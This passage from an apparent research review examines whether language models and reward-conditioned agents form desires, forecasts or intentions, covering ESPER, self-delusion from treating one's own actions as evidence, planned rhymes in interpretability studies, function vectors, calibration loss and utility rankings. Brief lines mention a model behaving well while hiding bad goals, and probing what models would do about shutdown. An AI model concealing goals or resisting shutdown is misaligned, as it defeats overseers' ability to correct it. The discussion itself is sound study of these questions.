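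The usual fix is to use labels that luck does not affect. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards instead of actual ones. In ESPER, the method Paster and colleagues developed, one network sorts the records into groups and a second is trained to predict what the environment will do next. The first network learns to form groups that do not improve this prediction, so lucky records cannot end up in a group of their own. ESPER then labels every record with its group's average score. In the gambling game, the sure option gets the label 1 and the gamble gets −2.5, so a target of 1 now leads to the sure option every time. In the game 2048, ESPER raised the share of games won from 57 to 81 per cent.

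A more recent robot model, *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), is conditioned on a yes-or-no label. *ExToken* (2026) explains that the training method first learns a value function from the records and uses it to estimate whether each action was better than average for its situation. The policy then learns to predict actions given this label, and can favour actions with a positive label. Such repairs reintroduce the value estimates that upside-down reinforcement learning was designed to avoid.

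### Mistaking a choice for an observation

A model that acts on its own predictions can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one with a prize in it and the other with a frog. In the records, an expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that doesn't know gives each box a probability of 0.5 and picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as if the expert had made it, it will conclude that the prize is certainly in box 1, although the right probability is still 0.5.

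Failure may not correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent, and the expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it counts the pull as an expert's, its probability that arm 3 is best changes from 0.2 to

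$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.25}{0.6 \times 0.25 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.75} = 0.33$$

so losing has made it more confident in the arm. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the simulated model settled mainly on a wrong arm.

The solution is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. An intervention is an event someone brings about from outside, so it is no evidence about its usual causes, though its effects are still evidence. The calculation then omits the 0.6 and the 0.1, and the probability that arm 3 is best falls to $0.25/(0.25 + 4 \times 0.75) = 0.08$. With this change, the model mostly chose the best arm by the end of all three runs.

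The model's mistake is about direction of fit. When it observes an expert's choice, it should change its estimate to match. But its own choice comes from that estimate, so treating the choice as an observation counts the estimate as evidence for itself. Anscombe's shopper would make a similar mistake if he wrote "butter" on his list, later mistook the list for the detective's record, and concluded that he had already bought butter.

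Ortega and colleagues point out that setting a goal is also an action. Suppose a robot can walk round a frozen pond for 6 points or cross it for 10, but gets nothing if the ice breaks. The ice holds on half of all days. A model is trained on records of robots that could tell when it would hold, but the model itself cannot tell. When given a target of 10, it will cross every time, because it treats the target as evidence that the ice will hold. It averages 5 points, less than the 6 it would have earned by walking round.

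To train a model out of this habit, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then ask the expert what they would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, while the model's own action stays in the history. The model learns not to treat its own past actions as evidence of what the expert knew. Recordings of the expert are not enough in general, because they don't show what the expert would do in situations the recordings never reached. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes the same delusion in a model that imitates a stock trader with private information, and finds that retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion. The problem matters little when the model can observe everything relevant that the expert knew.

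An agent's own choices can sometimes be real evidence. If two copies of a program each have to choose, one copy's choice is good evidence of the other's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has its agents form beliefs about their own actions so that they can account for other agents that are predicting them. The choice of box 1, however, is no evidence about the prize, because nothing connects the two.

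Language models face the same problem, since they read their own output. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that inserting a single sentence into a model's reasoning, saying that its second-choice action was correct, shifted the model's preference, though the effect was weaker later in the reasoning. Such a shift is reasonable if the sentence states something the model has worked out, but it is a delusion if the sentence was only sampled by chance.

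### Requesting good text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the method of labels to text. They trained small language models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.32 billion tokens. They put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence, based on an automatic scorer's rating. The model could then learn from offensive text without imitating it. When generation began with the "good" marker, the output's average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

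A web address can influence a model's output in a similar way. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting Wikipedia's address before the output made the output less toxic, especially if the model had seen such addresses in training. The address is false as a description, since the new text does not come from Wikipedia, but nobody corrects it because it is there to influence the text that follows.

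But the model can treat the address as evidence, and other evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the address gives a probability of 0.9 that the text comes from Wikipedia rather than the discussion site Reddit. If a user then adds a few rude sentences that are 50 times as likely on Reddit, the probability falls to 0.15. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that the model's belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context". Their model has a separate channel for a description of the coming text. The network uses this channel to predict words, but the words cannot change the channel's contents. Steering through the channel withstood hostile prompts that defeated other ways of steering comparable models. When nobody sets the channel, the model fills it with its own prediction of what the next passage will be like, so the channel can hold either a forecast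 or an instruction.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) separates prediction from the goal in another way. Its model learns to predict a marker for unsafe content, and the goal of avoiding that content comes from a search program, which steers away from continuations that are likely to lead to the marker.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* interprets ordinary prompts as conditions too, with the model predicting the rest of a text given that the text exists. Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there is no single solution, as a real article probably would. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model claimed to offer one. More ambitious requests are riskier because they describe less likely texts, and the most likely explanation for such a text may be strange. A model might continue a brilliant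 textbook as an April Fools' joke, or as the work of a hostile AI. The target of 10 at the frozen pond similarly selected whatever would make an unusual result likely.

### Whose goal is it?

One answer is that the goal belongs to whoever sets the target. At the board game Connect Four, Paster and colleagues' model almost always produced the result set as its target, whether a win or a loss. Its weights were the same for both, so nothing in them favours winning over losing. *MOSAIC* (2026) likewise leaves a language model's weights unchanged and learns fewer than ten input vectors for each safety rule. Adding or removing these vectors switches the rule on or off.

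The other answer is that the agent is the model together with its condition. The engineer wrote the first corridor robot's table of prizes, but the robot still heads for the prize after she leaves. People also get many of their goals from parents and employers. Sometimes nobody chooses the particular condition. Schmidhuber's robot, for example, follows a rule that sets the target at twice the highest reward so far. Schmidhuber also suggests training a second network to copy the successful behaviour without any "desire" input, which would leave no condition for anyone to write.

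A goal can come from one place and operate in another, so this second answer is correct on that point. But it also needs evidence that the condition operates as a desire, and the original Decision Transformer provides little. In the gambling game, an agent would always take the sure option whether it wanted as much reward as possible or exactly 1, but the model gambles a third of the time. If the losses from gambling doubled, a newly trained model would still gamble a third of the time, because the records with a score of 1 would be the same.

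A desire should also combine with any relevant belief about means. Suppose some recorded routes run from the charging point through the hall to an empty room, and others run from the kitchen through the hall to a prize. A planner with a map could switch routes at the hall and get from the charging point to the prize. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that models conditioned on a score cannot in general do this, even with unlimited data. ESPER and the robot model's value function deal with luck, but a system would also have to find new routes like this one before its target looked much like a desire.

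One could test whether a language model desires good code by editing the text it is continuing, as in the test for a desire for tested software. If the prompt describes the code's author as an expert but the code that follows gets more and more careless, a model that treats the description as evidence should eventually write careless code too, while a model that desires good code would tend to keep making repairs.

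*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes asking models questions such as what they would do if people wanted to shut them down, and comparing their answers with people's. A model much more goal-directed than people probably isn't just predicting a person, but it might be predicting an unusually goal-directed character. The paper also asks whether some prompt could make a base model do everything that a model trained on human feedback does. If so, that training may have only added a condition.

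## Planned words inside language models: predictions or plans?

Someone who asks a language model for a rhyming couplet requires a rhyme but lets the model choose the last word. The model could improvise, adding one likely word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could choose the last word first and write a line that leads up to it. It would then have a planning feature, an internal state that represents a later word and shapes the words before it. Such a state might be a prediction of how the line will end, or something closer to an intention to end it that way.

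### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such states in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Single neurons in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a rhyme. They used this network to trace which features contributed to an output, then checked the results by changing those features in the original model.

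Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model was more likely to end the line with "habit", and it changed the middle of the line to fit.

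The researchers also injected a "green" feature that they had found in another poem. The injection affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the "green" injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which does not rhyme. One of the "rabbit" lines they list as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

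These are good experiments because they changed the states instead of only observing them. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Choosing "an" for an accountant

Being able to read a later word from a model's internal state does not show that the model is planning. If a model is counting 0, 2, 4, 6, its state may well reveal the next few numbers, but counting needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore require a state that does two things:

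- In forward planning, the state causes the model to produce a particular word or concept at least two tokens later.
- In backward planning, the state also causes the model to write a context that prepares for that word.

For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and this may cause it to write "Austin" two tokens later. That is forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next, whatever the capital was.

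Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model has to take account of "accountant" before writing it. The largest model produced "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always produced "a". When they switched off features for words such as "accountant" in cases where a model had succeeded, the model became less likely to write "an". In cases where models had failed, making these features five times as active greatly improved their performance on "an", even for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

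Perhaps the "accountant" feature raises the probability of "an" directly, by simple association. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features so that only direct effects remained, the effect on "an" became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. This is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which five dogs become one and the model has to write "is" before "1". Some smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "are".

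### Disagreement about couplets

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, but usually began the second line without much of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. Changing the features for that sound made the larger models end on a different rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so there was some forward planning.

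To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the model had written under this influence, removed the last word and let the model supply it again. With the influence still on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often from these lines as from its original ones, so the new wording did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old wording did. With the influence off, the model went back to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. The first line was still there, and any good predictor of poetry would predict a second line that rhymes with it, so this result need not mean that a plan had survived the interference.

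Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, were more positive. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both base models and models with further training. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's internal state over 85 lines with each rhyme and took the difference between the two averages. Adding 1.5 times this difference at a single token pushed the model from one rhyme towards the other. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". It wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when pushed towards "-ight".

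They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and let the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the word fitted the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the rest of the second line must have favoured it. This standard is easier to meet than Hanna and Ameisen's, because a slight effect of the wording would show up once the first line was gone, but would be hard to detect while the first line and the added influence both favoured a rhyme.

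Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to questions. When they pushed a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the end of a question, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before it reached the noun. All 23 models showed this effect.

For rhymes, however, the method that worked in every model was to change the state at the last word of the first line. This may only change the model's record of the sound that ended the first line, rather than a plan for the next one. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, provide some evidence for this explanation. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of its completions, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever did, because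 they still used the state at the last word of the first line.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-3-27B are therefore the better candidates for planning a rhyme. Haiku is the stronger candidate because its features represent particular words it has not yet written. In many of the open models, the important state may be closer to a record of the text so far, like the detective's record of what is already in the basket.

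### A route through a grid

A couplet gives a model only a few words to plan. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied longer sequences of actions, using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a complete grid as text, showing walls, its own position and a goal, and chose one move at a time. It chose the best available move 97 per cent of the time in the smallest grids (7 by 7 squares) and 79 per cent of the time in 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

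When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first, as one would expect of an agent that wants to reach the goal and knows what keys are for. But in grids with a key and no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with goals, because collecting keys is common in games. If so, it was partly continuing a familiar pattern.

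They also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal state before it began to reason in writing. This network identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its true position. In grids with fairly few walls, over 80 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, but in the densest mazes only 37 per cent would have been. This suggests that many of the errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

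A second network predicted the model's next ten moves all at once from the model's state. It got the first four right in 13 per cent of cases before the written reasoning and 9 per cent afterwards, compared with 0.4 per cent for random guessing. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a network that could predict only the first move and repeated it would also beat random guessing. For the first move alone, accuracy rose from 40 per cent before the reasoning to 54 per cent after it.

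Arghal and colleagues did not change any of these states and left causal tests to later work. Even if a later test succeeded in changing the goal's position on the map, it might change only a belief, as it would in the robot that tracked a parcel with its camera.

### Function vectors

A planned word is a specific target, but a model can also represent a task. If a prompt contains "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model will usually continue with "dirty". Researchers can find the attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) that matter most for this and add up their outputs to get a function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state on another prompt can make the model give opposites there. The vector seems to work like an instruction to name the opposite, which the model can apply to many different words.

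Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors are less general than this. They tested four models on seven relations, such as opposites, synonyms and plurals, and presented each relation as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They compared vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles across open and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same question format had an average cosine of 0.90, so they grouped by format rather than by relation.

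The difference affected what the model wrote. In one test, the prompt mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with "salty". A function vector taken from open English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, apparently because answers in that format begin with one.

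Opiełka and colleagues also built "concept vectors" from heads that represent a relation in the same way across formats. These raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, though in general they had smaller effects than function vectors on familiar formats. In all four models, none of the five heads that best represented the relation was among the five that did most to produce the answer. The models have an abstract representation of opposites, but it is not the main cause of their answers.

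Results from Claude 3.5 Haiku were more encouraging. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced its antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese too. But they had to make the new features six times as active as normal, and they did not try multiple-choice questions, where the function vectors did worst.

### Five marks of intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams (not the Williams who wrote on counterfactual desire) asks whether function vectors and features for planned words resemble human intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#26 Iwan Williams*, he doubts that we can get a clear yes-or-no answer about language models, because a state may have some features of an intention and lack others.

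His paper *Intention-like representations in language models?* considers five such features. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe them as follows:

- Directive function: an intention has the function of making the world match its content.
- Distality: it can be about something far in the future.
- Abstraction: one can fulfil it in many different ways.
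- Commitment: it is fairly stable, fits with the person's other intentions and ends deliberation, so that the person resists reopening the question.
- Planning: it is a central part of a larger system of plans.

Williams thinks that planned words and function vectors both plausibly have a directive function in some models. Both can also have abstract content. The "rabbit" feature, for instance, led to quite different lines in different poems. The case for abstraction is weaker for function vectors, which depend heavily on the format of the question. The evidence for distality is that models represent things at least ten tokens ahead, which is only a short sentence, but Williams sees no reason why they could not represent things further off.

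The planned words are least like intentions when it comes to commitment. While Haiku was preparing to write "rabbit", "habit" was also active, and in cases like this the second word can still influence the line. Someone who has decided to end on "rabbit" should have stopped considering "habit". Planning is also doubtful, because the states constrain one another only loosely, whereas a person who intends to be in Oxford all day normally rules out lunch in Paris. The abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page calls the result "mixed", since the states are like intentions in many ways but differ from human intentions in important respects.

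### A forecast, a plan, or both?

Even strong evidence of backward planning does not show that a state is an intention. Suppose 60 per cent of writers would follow the carrot line with one ending in "rabbit", and the other 40 per cent with one ending in "habit". After "His hunger was", the first group writes "like" 30 per cent of the time and the second group 2 per cent. A model that only wants to be accurate, or that training has made accurate, should give "like" a probability of

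$$0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.02 \approx 0.19$$

If a researcher changes a model's forecast so that "habit" is certain, the probability of "like" falls to 0.02. So a pure forecast can produce the last word and shape the words before it, which satisfies both parts of Hanna and Ameisen's definition. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green", they may also have changed their model's forecast of what a poet would write.

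The argument from pretraining loss favours this interpretation for base models. Hanna and Ameisen add that pretraining may do little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct "an" even when a model fails to predict it.

Editing the text that a model is continuing, as in the test for a desire for tested software, could help to distinguish forecasts from plans. Suppose a researcher injects "green" at the line break in the poem about the moon, then replaces the start of the model's line with "Across the frozen", which rarely leads to "green". If the model was only forecasting "green", it should drop the word and might end the line with "lake". If it was planning to use "green", it should find another way to end on it, such as "Across the frozen fields that once were green". The injected word should not rhyme with the first line, because then even a model that was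 only forecasting would have a good reason to return to it, which was the difficulty with Hanna and Ameisen's result of nearly 60 per cent.

A test would need to check whether the model still uses the "green" state at the line break after the edit, not just whether the state survives. Models of this type process text from left to right, so later words cannot change the state they computed at an earlier token. Every such state would pass Smith's test for a desire, because it would persist whatever happened next. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. A researcher could measure whether those heads still influence the model's choice of words after the edit.

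A second test is to inject "green" and ask the model how the line will end, without letting it write the line. If the same state controls both the answer and the writing, it may be both a forecast and a plan, like an intention that is also a self-fulfilling belief. But the model could also predict the ending by forming a separate forecast from its plan, so the researcher would have to rule this out.

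| Reading of the "green" state | After an edit that leads away from "green" | When asked how the line will end |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The model accepts another ending. | The state produces the answer "green". |
| Plan | The model looks for another way to reach "green". | A separate estimate produces the answer. |
| Both | The model looks for another way to reach "green". | The same state produces the answer "green". |

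A model might drop "green" because it is too weak to find another way to end on it, so it would be best to use endings the model can reach when the prompt explicitly asks for them. The injected state would also have to be no stronger than the states for planned words normally are, since a large enough push could make the model write "green" whatever role that state usually plays.

### Reading internal states and watching behaviour

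Friedman and Duede doubt that experiments on single internal states can settle such questions. They think these methods are too fragile unless researchers also observe how a system behaves in many situations. For example, a person can believe something or merely accept it for some practical purpose. Either state may guide what she says, but acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief depends on the evidence. A classifier that picks out sentences a model treats as true does not show whether the model believes them or merely accepts them.

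They apply the same argument to Williams's doubts about commitment. People often carry out one plan in a way that keeps another open, so the continued influence of "habit" might be a sensible Plan B. This is a fair reply to the claim that an active alternative rules out commitment, but it doesn't show that Haiku is committed to anything. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", they got "habit", which is the result one would expect whether "habit" was a Plan B or a forecaster's second most likely ending.

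Friedman and Duede propose varying the model's training and instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see, and observing what it does. They compare this with research on electric fish. Biologists had studied how these fish respond to broad electrical signals, but found the mechanism that filters signals from prey only after watching the fish hunt and trying narrower signals.

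Chalmers argues for looking inside AI systems. People explain one another by what they believe, want and intend, and he expects such explanations to be central to understanding AI as well. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "rabbit" might be part of a belief, a hope or a plan. Arghal and colleagues cite him among those who think behaviour alone is not enough, and mention the danger that a system with bad goals might behave well while that served its purposes. Friedman and Duede quote a passage from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* in which Goldstein and Levinstein say that researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models, which partly makes up for having less evidence about their behaviour than about people's.

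That access gives researchers the numbers, but they still have to work out what the numbers do. Defenders of Chalmers's approach could therefore concede that a label such as "opposite" or "plan" is a hypothesis to be tested in situations unlike the one that suggested it. For example, the dependence of function vectors on format became clear only when researchers changed the format.

Friedman and Duede could concede that reading couplets would never have revealed "rabbit" at the line break, because an improvised couplet can look exactly like a planned one. They already allow that internal methods may produce important results, and deny only that these results are the largest part of the account. They would probably need those methods to show that "habit" is a backup plan rather than just a less likely prediction, by testing whether the model keeps "habit" available as a way to rhyme when the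 text rules out "rabbit".

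## Does training on reward add desire-like states?

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to forge a prescription, and it refuses 999 times out of 1,000, however she words the request. One could say that the assistant wants to keep the conversation off the subject, or that the underlying model firmly believes the assistant never discusses forgery and writes what it expects the assistant to write. Both descriptions predict the 999 refusals, but that doesn't make them equivalent.

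The belief and desire explanations differ in what else they predict. A belief about what assistants do should match how often they do it, while a desire need not match any frequency. If the model has such a belief, it should also make the same forecast when someone asks it what the assistant would say. A model with separate beliefs and desires should also keep its goals when it learns new facts, and keep its view of the facts when its goals change.

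On Millikan's functional account, how the model learned to refuse also matters. Supervised fine-tuning fits the model's estimates to fixed examples of refusals, as pretraining fits them to other text, so the resulting states have the function of matching text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own refusals, and training strengthens whatever produced the ones that scored well. Training then selects states for what they bring about, which is how directive states get their function. Two assistants could therefore refuse equally often, one because of a descriptive state and the other because of a directive one. On Smith's dispositional account, this history doesn't matter, so the evidence has to come from what the trained model does.

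### From forecasts to choices

A forecaster is calibrated if the things it calls 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured how well calibrated language models are when they answer questions. They had each model answer a question many times, counted "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, although nobody had trained them to be.

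The explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which is lowest when a model's estimates match the true frequencies. A model that is 70 per cent confident on questions where it is right 60 per cent of the time could reduce this loss by lowering its confidence. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

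Post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. OpenAI described the loss of calibration in its 2023 report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites for this finding. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same in six newer open models. After post-training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 69 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 63 per cent, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 7 to 17 percentage points. In Gemma 3 4B, the gap grew from 6 to 42 points. The chat format accounted for only a small part of the average increase.

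Reward offers a natural explanation for why a model might give an answer a higher probability than its chance of being right. Suppose that on a certain type of question, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and B the rest, and the model cannot tell the cases apart. A good forecaster gives A a probability of 0.6. But if each right answer earns a reward of 1, the best policy is to answer A every time. If the original model is a good forecaster and training includes the usual penalty for moving away from it, with $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model gives A a probability of 0.92. That probability reflects the reward for choosing A rather than an overconfident belief, just as a student can tick A in an exam without being certain of it.

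So after reward training, the 0.999 probability an assistant assigns to a refusal may not be a forecast. That removes one reason to call it a belief, but it doesn't make it a desire, because a system can have a policy without having desires. A robot that only stores a move for each square has a policy too. Poor calibration also isn't a sure sign of reward training, since Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models lose calibration too when they reason step by step before answering.

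The trained model may still have calibrated beliefs that don't show in its choices. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried asking models directly how confident they were, in percentages or in words, but the trained models were still less well calibrated than the base models. Calibration improved more when the researchers presented an answer as the user's instead of the assistant's, which lowered the models' average confidence in it by 16 to 27 points, depending on how they asked. They tested every option in both positions, including answers the model would not have chosen, so the extra confidence came from the answer's position in the conversation and not from the model's judgement of the question. It could reflect either a prediction that assistants stand by their answers or a learned policy of standing by them.

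*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gives another reason to be cautious about inferring a model's beliefs from its answers. It compared Llama 2 before and after training on human feedback and found that the answers depended more on the wording of the question after this training.

An older comparison of base models with models trained on human feedback bears more directly on direction of fit. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that training on human feedback made models worse at predicting other people's text, even text from chats with assistants. Further training on that text did not bring them level with the base models. But they were very good at predicting their own text. On its own output, one such model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. It also reused the same long phrases, in the same order,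 in many answers to one prompt.

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent has to make its own future predictable, while a predictor has to preserve the uncertainty in real text. Such an agent would reduce its errors by changing the text, which is a world-to-mind direction of fit. However, a model that had only learned a narrow range of phrases could also predict its own output easily. When Li and colleagues made the trained model's output about as varied as the base model's, the trained model was still more confident, so a lack of variety is not the whole explanation. To test whether the model satisfies Smith's account, a researcher would have to push it off its usual course and see whether it returns.

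### Predicting a refusal and refusing

If a model refuses because it expects the assistant to refuse, it should be able to forecast the refusal. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tests this directly. A model reads a request and predicts whether it will refuse. It then receives the same request in a new conversation that does not include the prediction, so it cannot refuse merely to be consistent with its earlier answer. The requests range from safe educational questions to clearly harmful ones.

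The evidence from related tests is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises two earlier studies. Laine and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and several other models predicted their own outputs fairly well, but were barely better than chance at predicting which of two rules they would follow when both applied equally well to a case. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained on the same task, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

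Models seem to be weak at predicting their own refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to write questions that it would refuse. This produced far fewer usable questions than generating them from a few examples and applying the same screening rule. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions with their measured behaviour and concludes that what models say about themselves is generic.

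When a model forecasts that it will help and then refuses, the refusal does not come from the belief it reported. This counts against the "firm belief" description, but it is not evidence of desire, because people are also bad at predicting their own tics and habits, which are not desires. The model might also form one forecast when it answers questions about an assistant and a different one when it writes the assistant's next line.

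Post-training also affects how models predict people's decisions. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict more than 10,000 decisions that people made in bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games, and in repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted the decisions better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22. The post-trained models did better on one-shot games and simple lotteries, where people follow theory more closely. Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training shifts predictions from what people do towards what they approve of.

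Post-training seems to have changed the models' forecasts of human behavior as well as their policy. When the models were told to predict a human, the base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 against the post-trained models in bargaining and negotiation. If post-training had only added a desire, that instruction should have restored the original forecasts. But post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, so the result does not show that training on reward caused the change.

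*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment on Claude models that comes closer to separating what a model meant to write from what the text contains. Researchers inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's answer. In the next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When the researchers also injected a representation of "bread" into the model's state before that turn, it accepted the word as intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most clearly, though such abilities were generally unreliable.

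The model that disowns "bread" resembles Anscombe's shopper, who blames his purchases, not his list, when the two don't match. But the earlier state could also have been a forecast. If the model was only predicting text and had not expected "bread", it might predict that the writer would now apologise. The injection would have made the word less surprising, and so an apology less likely. On a functional account, too, the experiment leaves open whether training selected the earlier state to guide the answer or only to predict it.

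### Coherent rankings of outcomes

Desires should rank outcomes and combine with beliefs about how likely each outcome is. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this in 23 models. Using a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, they asked each model which of two it preferred and required it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options swapped. They then gave each outcome a utility with a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, chosen to fit the rule

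$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted the rule better. In the largest models, the chance of a preference cycle (preferring $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$) fell below 1 per cent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the value they gave to a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the weighted average of the values they gave to individual candidates winning. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked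 option more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Their results are good evidence that the models' answers are orderly and take probability into account, but much weaker evidence that reward training is the cause, since the main comparison is between smaller and larger models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pretraining data explains why large models' rankings resemble one another. A model that only predicts what a thoughtful assistant would answer could also produce an orderly ranking.

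*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) objects that the method concentrates on stated preferences, not on choices the model has reason to think are real. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the rankings motivate behaviour. They repeated the procedure with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked each model to write competition entries: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If the work won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low.

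Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, which is about chance. The models could do better, since adding an explicit call for effort produced the better piece 77 per cent of the time. What the prize would fund also made some difference, as work for a harmful cause won only about 40 per cent of comparisons with work for no stated cause.

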